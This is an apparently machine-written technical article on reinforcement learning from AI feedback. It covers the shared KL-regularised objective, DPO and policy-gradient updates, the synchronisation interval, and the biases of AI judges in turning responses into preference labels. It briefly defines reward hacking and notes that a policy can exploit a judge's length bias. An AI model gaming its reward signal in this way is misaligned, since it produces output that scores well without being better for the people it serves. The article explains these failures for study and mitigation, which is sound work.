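# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback: offline, closed-loop and online training

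## What the three variants share and where they part

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a family of methods for training a language model on a language model's judgements. One model writes responses to prompts. Another model, or the same one under different instructions, compares or scores the responses, and training then makes the favoured kind more likely. The methods derive from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the responses, and they keep most of its techniques.

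The variants differ mainly in when the judging happens. In offline training, a judge labels a fixed dataset once, before training starts. In each round of closed-loop training, the model writes new responses, a judge labels them, and the model trains on them before writing the next round's responses. In online training, the model writes responses and receives scores continually while its weights change.

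### Policies, preference labels and reward models

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Researchers call the model in training the policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses. Training changes $\theta$ and so moves probability from some responses to others.

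A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on the output of many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answers only with Jacob Zuma's name. GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, and the human annotator prefers GPT-4's answer. The label doesn't include the reason for this preference or a grade for either answer. Some labels give a probability instead, such as 0.8 that the second response is better. A language model that produces preference labels is called a judge or annotator.

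A reward model learns from such labels to score any single response. Engineers usually build one by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model with a layer that outputs one number, then training the model until preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. Reward models are useful because they can score responses that no person or judge has compared, but the scores are not guaranteed to be sensible for text unlike the text in the labels.

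Cost explains much of the move from human labels to AI labels. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the price of one AI label at under a cent. At those rates, a dataset of 100,000 comparisons costs about $100,000 or more from people and less than $1,000 from a model. The AI labels also had to be useful, and Lambert dates dependable judging to the GPT-4 generation of models. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels have less noise and more bias. Random errors tend to cancel as a dataset grows, but a judge's systematic preference for long answers, for example, does not. Lambert also reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive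 advantage, so the replacement is far from complete.

The term RLAIF comes from *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. They wrote a constitution (a list of principles), had a language model use it to choose the better of two responses, and ran the usual RLHF pipeline on the model's choices.

### The shared objective

The main methods in all three variants start from the same objective. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before preference training. The objective is

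$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The KL divergence in the other term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses sampled from the policy, and it equals zero only when the two distributions agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Liu and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward is an estimate, and a policy that maximises it without restraint can drift into responses that score well because the estimate is wrong. This failure, in which the measured reward rises but the quality it is meant to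 measure does not, is called reward hacking.

The objective has an exact solution, which takes only a few lines to find. Write $\rho(x,y)$ for the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they merge into a single average of $r(x,y) - \beta\log\rho(x,y)$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\log\rho(x,y) - r(x,y)/\beta$. Now define

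$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is there only to make the probabilities sum to one. With this substitution the quantity to minimise becomes, for each prompt, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly where $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy: the reference model, with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

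Lowering $\beta$ makes the optimal policy favor higher-reward responses more strongly. Suppose there are only two responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy picks the better response 73% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of picking it rise to about 22,000 to 1.

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible text. The common update rules avoid this sum in two ways. A policy gradient moves the model towards $\pi^*$ by sampling and scoring responses, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the equations so that $Z(x)$ cancels out.

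### From labels to weight updates

Both routes need a link between rewards and preference labels, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring one response over another depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

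The subscripts $w$ and $l$ stand for the winning and losing responses. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training a reward model means adjusting its weights to maximise the average of $\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$ over the labelled pairs. Because the formula contains only differences between rewards, adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

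DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Lambert gives the derivation in full; the core of it is to solve the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\rho^*(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x),$$

where $\rho^*(x,y)$ is the optimal policy's probability of the response divided by the reference model's.

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one response's reward from the other's. Both belong to the same prompt, so the two $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms cancel, and what remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ by the policy in training, and asking for the labels to be as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss:

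$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ is the probability that the policy in training gives the response, divided by the reference model's. The quantity $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y)$ acts as an implicit reward. Each step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight proportional to $\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)$. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every implicit reward is zero and every pair has weight one half. Once the winner's implicit reward exceeds the loser's by 3, the weight is only about 0.05, so the pairs that the policy still orders wrongly contribute most to later updates.

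Liu and colleagues point out that the derivation assumes that a single hidden score explains all the preferences and that Bradley-Terry describes how scores become choices. A more practical weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. It can fall while both probabilities fall, as long as the losing response's probability falls faster. Lambert describes this happening in practice, with the lost probability going to text that appears in neither response.

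The policy gradient takes the other route. Treat the whole response as one action, fold the KL penalty into the reward by writing $R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y)$, and the gradient of the objective is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

The trainer samples responses from the policy, scores them, subtracts a baseline $b(x)$ from each score, and changes each response's log-probability in proportion to the difference, so responses that score below the baseline become less likely. Subtracting the baseline makes individual updates less noisy. It leaves the average gradient unchanged because $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$ is the gradient of a sum of probabilities, which is always one, so the expectation is zero. *RL from Xuhui's Perspective*, a personal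 blog, gives an example with eight sampled responses whose rewards are all zero or more. Without a baseline, none of the responses is ever pushed down, but centring the rewards lets the update push some up and others down.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, uses the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt as its baseline (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*). If four responses earn rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the baseline is 0.6 and the policy gradient multiplies their log-probability gradients by 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. DPO would typically train on only the best and worst of these responses and ignore the size of the gap between their rewards.

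### Four questions that loose usage runs together

The policy gradient and the DPO loss place different requirements on where the training responses come from. The policy gradient is an expectation over $y\sim\pi_\theta$, so the responses have to come from the current policy, or the formula needs a correction. The DPO loss is an expectation over a set of labelled pairs and does not depend on where those pairs came from. DPO can therefore be used online, and reinforcement learning can be used offline with a correction. People often call DPO an offline method and reinforcement learning an online one, but those labels only describe how each was first used.

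Training setups can differ in four separate ways. The first is which model wrote the responses. Training is on-policy if the current policy wrote them, and off-policy if an earlier version or another model did. The second is when the responses are labelled. A judge can label them all in advance, label a fresh batch between rounds, or work inside the training loop. The third is whether the labeller stays the same throughout. It may change because someone retrains it or because the policy serves as its own judge. The fourth is the update rule, such as DPO or a policy gradient method.

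Published descriptions, even careful ones, can classify the same method differently. In a comparison table, *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) marks the iterative DPO of Xu and colleagues as having on-policy responses and online feedback. Lanchantin and colleagues cite the same paper by Xu and colleagues as an example of making DPO "semi-online". Neither description is wrong, because the responses come from the policy of the latest round, which is the current policy if one counts rounds but an older version if one counts individual weight updates.

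The table answers the four questions for the methods that come up most.

| Method | Who writes the responses | When the labels or scores arrive | Does the labeller change? | Update rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Another model, or the policy before training | Before training | No | DPO |
| Iterative DPO | The policy from the previous round | Between rounds | Usually not | DPO |
| Self-rewarding training | The policy from the previous round | Between rounds | Yes, the policy is its own judge | DPO |
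| RLAIF with a frozen reward model | An existing model for the reward model's training pairs; the current policy during reinforcement learning | AI labels before training; reward scores at every step | No | Policy gradient |
| Online DPO with a reward model | The current policy | At every step | No | DPO |
| Online DPO with a live judge | The current policy | At every step | No, unless someone edits its prompt | DPO |
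| Policy gradient with a live judge | The current policy | At every step | No, unless someone edits its prompt | Policy gradient |

Self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the only entry whose labeller changes by design. Its other three answers are the same as those for iterative DPO, so comparing the two isolates the effect of a changing labeller. The two rows with a policy gradient differ in more than one column, so it would be hard to tell from their results alone which difference mattered.

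### Offline and off-policy

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that sorts the field by the source of the training text, distinguishes two pairs of terms. Training is "offline" if it uses a fixed dataset and "online" if it keeps mixing in fresh interaction. It is "off-policy" if the responses came from an outside source and "on-policy" if they came from the current learner.

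Training on an offline dataset is nearly always off-policy, even if the policy itself wrote every response just before training began. The data are on-policy for the first update, but that update changes the weights, and as Guo and colleagues note, the dataset then comes from an older version of the policy. They distinguish two gaps between the dataset and the policy. An initial gap exists when another model wrote the data, and supervised training on the same dataset can narrow it beforehand. A gradual gap grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, and nothing done before training can prevent it.

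Guo and colleagues showed that the initial gap is real by comparing the probabilities that GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, assigned to its own responses and to responses by Google's PaLM 2-S to the same kind of prompt. It assigned clearly lower probabilities to PaLM's responses. One would expect roughly this result from any two different models, so the test doesn't show how much the gap harms training.

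Off-policy training need not be offline. A judge could label a stronger model's responses during training, so the feedback would be fresh even though the policy being trained didn't write the responses. Guo and colleagues mention a milder version, in which a trainer mixes fresh data with old, and add that few people do it. Their formal definition of "online" requires responses from the current policy, which ties "online" to "on-policy" more closely than Zhao and colleagues do. This probably helps explain why so many readers treat the two terms as synonyms.

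DPO needs very little change to run online. Guo and colleagues' algorithm draws a prompt, samples two responses from the current policy, asks a judge which is better, takes one gradient step on the DPO loss, and repeats with the new weights. They report that human raters preferred the results to those of offline DPO. The weights $\theta$ now affect both the loss and the sampling that produced the pair, and an exact gradient would have to account for both. Guo and colleagues ignore the dependence through sampling and treat each labelled pair as if it came from a fixed dataset. Online DPO therefore differs from a policy gradient, although both learn from the policy's own responses. Lanchantin and colleagues caution more generally that DPO has no theoretical guarantee that a fall in its loss will raise expected reward.

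### Why standard RLAIF is a mixture

Standard RLAIF has two stages that differ in timing, so neither term fits the whole method. In the first stage, a judge compares pairs of responses from an existing model, and engineers train a reward model on the results. All the AI labels come from this stage. In the second, reinforcement learning begins. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them immediately, and the policy gradient updates the weights. Guo and colleagues therefore class the reinforcement learning step as online and on-policy, and discuss the reward model's training separately.

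The mixture matters because the judge scored responses from the model that supplied the pairs, while the reward model has to score responses from a policy that changes with every update. According to Guo and colleagues, most RLAIF and RLHF runs do not retrain the reward model during this process, so the policy's responses grow less like the examples the reward model was trained on. This mismatch between an ageing reward model or dataset and the current policy is called staleness. In offline DPO, the dataset becomes stale. RLAIF uses fresh responses, but its reward model becomes stale, which is harder to notice because new scores keep arriving at every step. Retraining the reward model alongside the policy would help in principle, but Guo and colleagues expect it to greatly complicate the pipeline and raise its cost.

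With a live judge, this chain no longer includes a reward model. The judge is itself a fixed model, so it could also be unreliable on unfamiliar text, but it did not learn its preferences from one narrow batch of an older policy's responses.

### The synchronisation interval

Lanchantin and colleagues use one number to describe the continuous range between training on a fixed dataset and generating fresh responses at every update. Their system keeps two copies of the policy on separate processors. The trainer receives the weight updates, while the generator writes the responses and periodically loads the trainer's current weights. The synchronisation interval $s$ is the number of weight updates between one load and the next.

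At $s=1$ the generator always has the latest weights, and training is fully online. At $s=100$ the last batch before a refresh contains responses from a model that is 99 updates old. At $s=\infty$ the generator keeps the weights it had before training started, and training is offline. Lanchantin and colleagues call the settings in between semi-online, and they ran DPO at $s=1$, $5$, $10$, $100$ and $\infty$.

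The word "iterative" usually refers to a coarser schedule, in which the policy trains on a whole dataset before it generates the next one. How coarse that is depends on the dataset's size, so the same interval can mean heavy reuse of old prompts in one experiment and none in another. Lanchantin and colleagues' instruction-following runs use 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, so one pass through the data takes about 32 updates and an interval of 100 updates is longer than three passes. Their mathematics set has more than 250,000 training problems in batches of 64, so one pass takes about 4,000 updates and the same interval covers about a fortieth of the data.

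"Closed-loop" has no fixed meaning in this literature. Papers more often use "iterative" or "semi-online", which differ only in how often the generator gets new weights. Closed-loop retraining as described at the outset, in rounds on newly labelled responses, covers the longer intervals between these weight changes, from a few dozen training updates to several passes over a dataset.

In practice, DPO is the main method used across this range. A policy gradient can use slightly old responses if it corrects for their age. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual choice in early RLHF, weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one and clips that ratio when it moves too far from 1, but this works only over a few updates. Lanchantin and colleagues found no proof that the same correction is valid for GRPO, whose baseline applies to whole responses, so they ran GRPO only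 at $s=1$.

The interval $s$ measures only the gradual gap, which is how far the policy has moved since the generator last took its weights. It doesn't capture the initial gap that exists when a different model wrote the dataset. It also doesn't show whether the reference model was refreshed, which Lanchantin and colleagues did along with the generator in some runs but not in others. Most importantly, it doesn't record the age of the labeller. Athene-RM-8B, an off-the-shelf reward model that never changed, scored the instruction-following runs at $s=1$, so the scoring standard was as old as in an offline run even though the responses were as fresh as possible.

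## How an AI judge's answer becomes a training label

Turning a judge's next-token probabilities into a preference label requires a prompt, a rule for reading the answer, and a correction for the order of the two responses. All three training variants can use this procedure, and its errors carry over into training.

### One label from start to finish

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes each step from the judge's answer to the training label. The judge was PaLM 2, a Google model that came in several sizes, and one of its tasks was to pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post.

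The prompt starts with instructions. The short version describes the judge as an expert rater and instructs it to answer 1 or 2 to indicate the better summary. The long version resembles the guidelines that human annotators get, and first defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Worked examples may follow the instructions. The post and the two summaries come next, and the prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=" so that the natural next token is a number.

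The judge doesn't have to write anything. Lee and colleagues read off the log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ of the tokens "1" and "2" and apply a softmax:

$$P(1)=\frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}}, \qquad P(2)=1-P(1).$$

Exponentiating a log-probability gives back the probability, which means the softmax only rescales the two probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.63 and "2" a probability of 0.27, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. After rescaling, the first summary gets 0.70 and the second gets 0.30.

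The judge then sees the same pair in reverse order. Call the summaries A and B. A came first on the first pass and got 0.70. Suppose it gets 0.50 on the second pass, when it comes second. The average is 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. Training can use these averages directly as a soft label, or round them to the hard label "A is better".

Suppose the judge's log-odds in favour of summary A are $c+b$ when A comes first and $c-b$ when it comes second, where $c$ comes from the content of the summaries and $b$ from position bias. The two passes give probabilities $\sigma(c+b)$ and $\sigma(c-b)$, and their average exceeds one half exactly when $c$ is positive. The averaged label therefore favours the same summary as the content does, however large $b$ is, but it can become very weak. With $c=0.5$ and no position bias, the judge would favour A with probability 62%. With $b=3$, the two passes give 97%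 and 8%, which average to 52%. Position bias therefore still causes a loss of information after averaging, and averaging requires a second pass through the judge.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often the judge picked the same position in both orders. The extra-small PaLM 2 did so on 56% of pairs, the small one on 21% and the large one on 18%. On those pairs, the large model nearly always favoured the first summary and the two smaller models the second. A fixed correction that assumed judges favour the first summary would have made the smaller models' bias worse.

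Judges that return only a verdict, with no probabilities, need a different rule. One option is to record a win only if the verdict is the same in both orders and a tie otherwise, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does for evaluation. This can discard correct verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares ways to reduce judge bias, found that order-swapping lowered every judge's accuracy by 4 to 13 percentage points on LLMBar, a test set where one response is clearly better and a tie is never right.

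### Reasoning, principles, scores and checklists

The judge can write an explanation before it answers. Lee and colleagues replaced the end of the prompt with a request for an explanation, let the judge write one, appended it to the original prompt, and then read the probabilities of "1" and "2". With the short instructions, agreement with human labels rose from 76.1% to 77.5% on summaries, from 67.8% to 69.1% on helpful dialogue and from 69.4% to 70.6% on harmless dialogue. With longer instructions, the gain was only 0.6 points on summaries and close to zero on dialogue. Some explanations were wrong. In one, the judge faulted a summary for saying that the writer's girlfriend had graduated from college, when the summary didn't say that.

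Worked examples in the prompt helped even less. They raised agreement on harmless dialogue to 72.1%, but using eight cut agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%. Sampling 16 different explanations per pair and averaging the resulting labels also lowered agreement on summaries, from 78.0% to between 76.2% and 72.8%, with larger drops when Lee and colleagues sampled more randomly.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, found that reasoning clearly improved their larger models' accuracy on 438 test comparisons, and that averaging over five explanations gave a further small boost. Later results are less favourable to reasoning. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that judging without reasoning beat judging with it in 30 of 40 cases when the final judgement used the probabilities of all possible answers. Mikhailov, Ahmad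 and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and found no consistent gain from asking for reasons. Their judges also wrote explanations that fitted their own verdicts even when people disagreed with those verdicts, so a coherent explanation is weak evidence that a label is right.

Bai and colleagues also varied the judge's instructions. They wrote 16 principles about harmlessness and drew one at random for each pair of responses. One principle is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The judge chooses between options (A) and (B), and the rescaled probabilities become the label, much as in the PaLM 2 procedure. The judge applies only one principle to each pair, but a reward model trained on all 182,831 comparisons learns something like a blend of the 16. Bai and colleagues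 thought the result was more robust than with a single principle throughout. They also rewrote some principles to discourage overly accusatory responses, which seemed to improve the trained model. Both are qualitative impressions that they didn't support with measurements.

A judge can also score one response at a time, for instance from 1 to 10. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of judges for a dental hygiene coach, puts each response in its own prompt so that the order of responses can't bias the judge. Comparing two scores gives a preference label unless the scores are equal. Lee and colleagues also tried using such scores directly as rewards during reinforcement learning.

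With a checklist, the judge answers a separate question for each criterion and a formula combines the answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tests a version of this on typed decision models, most of which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each allowed answer instead of text. They do in one step what Lee and colleagues did by reading off two tokens. The checklist has six questions about each pair, and the formula takes the mean of the six probabilities. Splitting up the criteria does not always help. For the judges in PRIMEAPE, it made little difference on average without explanations and lowered every judge's score with them.

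### Soft, hard and clamped labels

Let $q$ be the probability that the label gives to response A, and let $\Delta$ be the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. The training loss for the pair is

$$-q\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

and its derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta)-q$. The loss therefore stops pulling once $\sigma(\Delta)=q$, which means $\Delta=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. A label of 0.6 asks for a reward gap of 0.41, and a label of 0.9 asks for 2.20. A hard label sets $q=1$, and no finite gap satisfies it. Hard labels also treat a pair that the judge called at 55% exactly like one it called at 99%.

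Soft labels are better than hard ones only if the judge's probabilities are reasonably accurate. A judge is calibrated if, among all the pairs where it gives 70% to one response, that response is the better one about 70% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels led to much better results than hard ones when the judge answered without reasoning, and they suspected calibration was the cause. Their judge's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on their test questions. The 2025 study of judgment distributions also found an advantage in using the probabilities, though it tested only the judging step and did not train on the labels. In 92 of 120 cases, a probability-weighted mean of the possible answers was more accurate than the single most likely answer.

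When a judge writes out its reasoning before answering, the explanation usually names a winner. The next token is then almost certain, so its probability comes out near 0 or 1 even when the case was close. That probability reflects what the judge has just written more than how sure it would otherwise have been. One could average over several sampled explanations per pair, but this multiplies the computation. Bai and colleagues instead clamped the labels, replacing any probability outside a chosen range with the nearest end of that range. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly and 40–60% helped more, so they used 40–60% for their main results. Without clamping, the trained models learned to give more extreme responses.

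The formula for the gap suggests why such a narrow range could work. A label of 0.999 trains the reward model toward a gap of 6.9, while a label clamped to 0.6 trains it toward a gap of 0.41. Clamping therefore preserves which response the judge preferred but removes almost all of the label's false confidence. However, the comparison of ranges includes no figures and covers only one model family from 2022, so there is little reason to think that 40–60% would be the best range for a current judge.

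### How often judges agree with people

Lee and colleagues used three sizes of PaLM 2 to judge summaries. The large model agreed with human labels 78.0% of the time, the small one 73.8% and the extra-small one 62.7%. People agree with each other on an estimated 73–77% of pairs in the same dataset, so Lee and colleagues concluded that the large model did well.

The comparison favors the judge because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident, which removes many of the close calls, while the human estimate is for the dataset in general. On dialogue, where they didn't filter by confidence, their best prompts reached 69.1% agreement for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

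Small differences in agreement may still matter. People preferred summaries from a policy trained on labels with 78.0% agreement over those from a policy trained on labels with 76.1% agreement 59% of the time. This comparison covers only one pair of policies, and the preferred policy's reward model matched held-out human labels less often than the other policy's did, at 74.2% against 77.9%.

Recent measurements vary so much by task that no single number could replace the 78%. In PRIMEAPE, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched human labels 68.8% of the time and GPT-5 65.6%, with three possible answers (A, B or a tie) and averaged over languages and criteria. But always giving the most common label scores 66.0%, largely because people called 94.6% of the safety comparisons a tie. Macro-F1, which weights the three answers equally, separates the judges from this strategy much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 49.4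 and GPT-5 46.8, against 28.3 for always giving the most common label.

Other studies use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of 0.40 with the majority of human votes, and adding a one-sentence instruction to judge conservatively raised this to 0.48. GPT-5.5 reached 0.591, while human experts reached 0.724 with one another. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports a much smaller gap between AI-human and human-human agreement. Its judge decides only whether a response commits one specific violation from a rubric, and it agreed with people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), compared with 88.9% (kappa 0.76) between people. That test has only 90 cases, but it makes sense that agreement is higher when the prompt leaves less room for personal judgment.

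*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compares GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as judges of answers about human rights cases. The three models agreed with each other far more than the human annotators did, but even GPT-5.5, the closest to the human ranking, had a rank correlation with it of only 0.33. Adding more judges won't help much if they share the same mistakes. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, found that a majority vote of eight judges matched human labels only about half the time in a three-way choice, and that a single small model trained on human preferences did better.

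### Random errors shrink the signal

The damage that a wrong label does depends on what kind of error it is. Start with purely random error. Let $p$ be the true probability that people prefer A to B, and suppose that each label gets flipped with probability $e$, regardless of what the responses contain. A label then favours A either because A won and no flip occurred, or because B won and a flip did:

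$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e+(1-2e)\,p.$$

If $p=0.9$ and $e=0.22$, the observed preference is $\tilde p=0.22+0.56\times0.9=0.724$. Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward gap is the log-odds, so it shrinks from $\log(0.9/0.1)=2.20$ to $\log(0.724/0.276)=0.96$. The gap keeps its sign for every $p$ as long as $e$ is below one half, because $\tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2e)(p-\tfrac12)$.

A reward model trained on enough randomly flipped labels would still rank the two responses correctly, but the gap between their scores would be too small. For a close pair, the signal shrinks to 56% while the noise stays about the same, so it takes roughly three times as many labels to establish which response is better. Some versions of the DPO loss account for this kind of label noise. Clamping a label to 60% can also be read as assuming that a confident verdict has a 40% chance of being wrong, since the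 formula gives 0.6 when $p=1$ and $e=0.4$.

The 0.22 in the example is how often the large PaLM 2 disagrees with human labels. Its error rate can differ from this because the human labels contain errors too. Suppose two people agree 75% of the time because each independently gets about 15% of pairs wrong. A judge that agrees with one of them 78% of the time would then be wrong on about 10%. This is only an illustration, because the two agreement figures come from different selections of pairs and nobody has shown that the errors are independent.

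Liu and colleagues describe a common alternative to the flipping model of random error, in which an annotator's reliability multiplies the reward gap before it enters the sigmoid. A reliability of 0.44 would turn a probability of 0.9 into the same 0.724. The two models differ on easy pairs. With a true gap of 6, the flipping model still predicts that 22% of labels are wrong, while the reliability model predicts about 7%. The reliability model seems closer to how judges behave, since they probably make most of their mistakes on close calls.

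### Systematic errors survive any number of labels

Now suppose the judge is biased toward long answers. Answer A is shorter than answer B but better, with a true reward gap of 1, so people would choose it 73% of the time. The bias adds 1.5 to the log-odds of B, which lowers the log-odds of A to −0.5 and the judge's probability for A to 38%. More such labels make the 38% estimate more precise, so the reward model learns the wrong order with greater confidence. It also learns to reward length in general, which a policy can later exploit.

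Telling the two kinds of error apart takes care, because a judge may change its verdict even when it gets the same prompt twice. Lukassen and colleagues send each original prompt twice and also send altered versions, for instance with the responses swapped or a fake citation added to the worse one. Their measure, the excess, is the share of verdicts that change after the alteration minus the share that change on repetition. If 12% change after a swap and 9% change on repetition, the excess is 3 percentage points. By this test, the order of the responses hardly affects judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it does affect all eight typed decision models.

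Position bias is still common in cheaper and older judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and got inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% from Qwen3-4B and 76.2% from Llama3-8B. These rates include verdicts that would have changed if the judge had seen the same order twice. The bias can also strongly favour one position. On a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) lists 908 comparisons in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. The model picked the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in one. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 142 order-dependent comparisons and leaned much less towards the second summary.

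Length bias is harder to judge because people also tend to prefer longer responses, sometimes for good reason. The useful measure is therefore how much stronger the judge's preference is than people's. In PRIMEAPE, ten of the twelve judges chose the longer response more often than the human annotators did. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of the four models it compared, but not in the fourth, Skywork. The bias therefore depends on the judge, and an overall agreement rate would not reveal it. Reversing the order of the responses does not correct it, because their lengths stay the same.

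Formatting seems to matter more. *Judging the Judges* paired responses with versions formatted in markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bold text and bullet points. People preferred the markdown version 57% of the time. Four of the five judges preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time, and only GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the human rate. Reasoning before the verdict did reduce the bias, lowering the score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. This reduction is a better argument for written reasoning than its effect on overall agreement.

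Tone can have a similar effect. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone cut a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Most other alterations mainly changed verdicts the model had been unsure of. The researchers also found that good calibration gave no protection against bias. This limits what soft labels can do, because a judge can correctly estimate how often it errs on ordinary pairs and still shift toward the worse answer whenever a particular cue appears.

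The evidence on whether judges favour their own writing is the most disputed, because a strong model's responses may be better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compares the scores judges gave their own responses with the scores they gave others'. Before controls, GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher and Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for other differences. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for quality by subtracting a trusted judgement of each response's quality from the judge's score. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) looks only at cases where the judge's own response is worse, and tests whether the judge picks it more often than it picks an equally bad response from another model.

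Some preference seems to remain after such checks. Mikhailov and colleagues compared each judge with human annotators and with unrelated judges. They found a bias towards the judge's own model family in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related response model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that merely behave like them.

The effect of a judge's bias toward responses from its own model family depends on where the two responses come from. If a dataset mixes responses from several models, this bias can determine which model the policy learns to imitate. In closed-loop and online training, both responses come from the same policy, so neither has an advantage because of which model wrote it. The judge can still prefer the response that reads more like its own writing, and each such label moves the policy slightly toward that style.

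## Offline training on a fixed AI-labelled dataset

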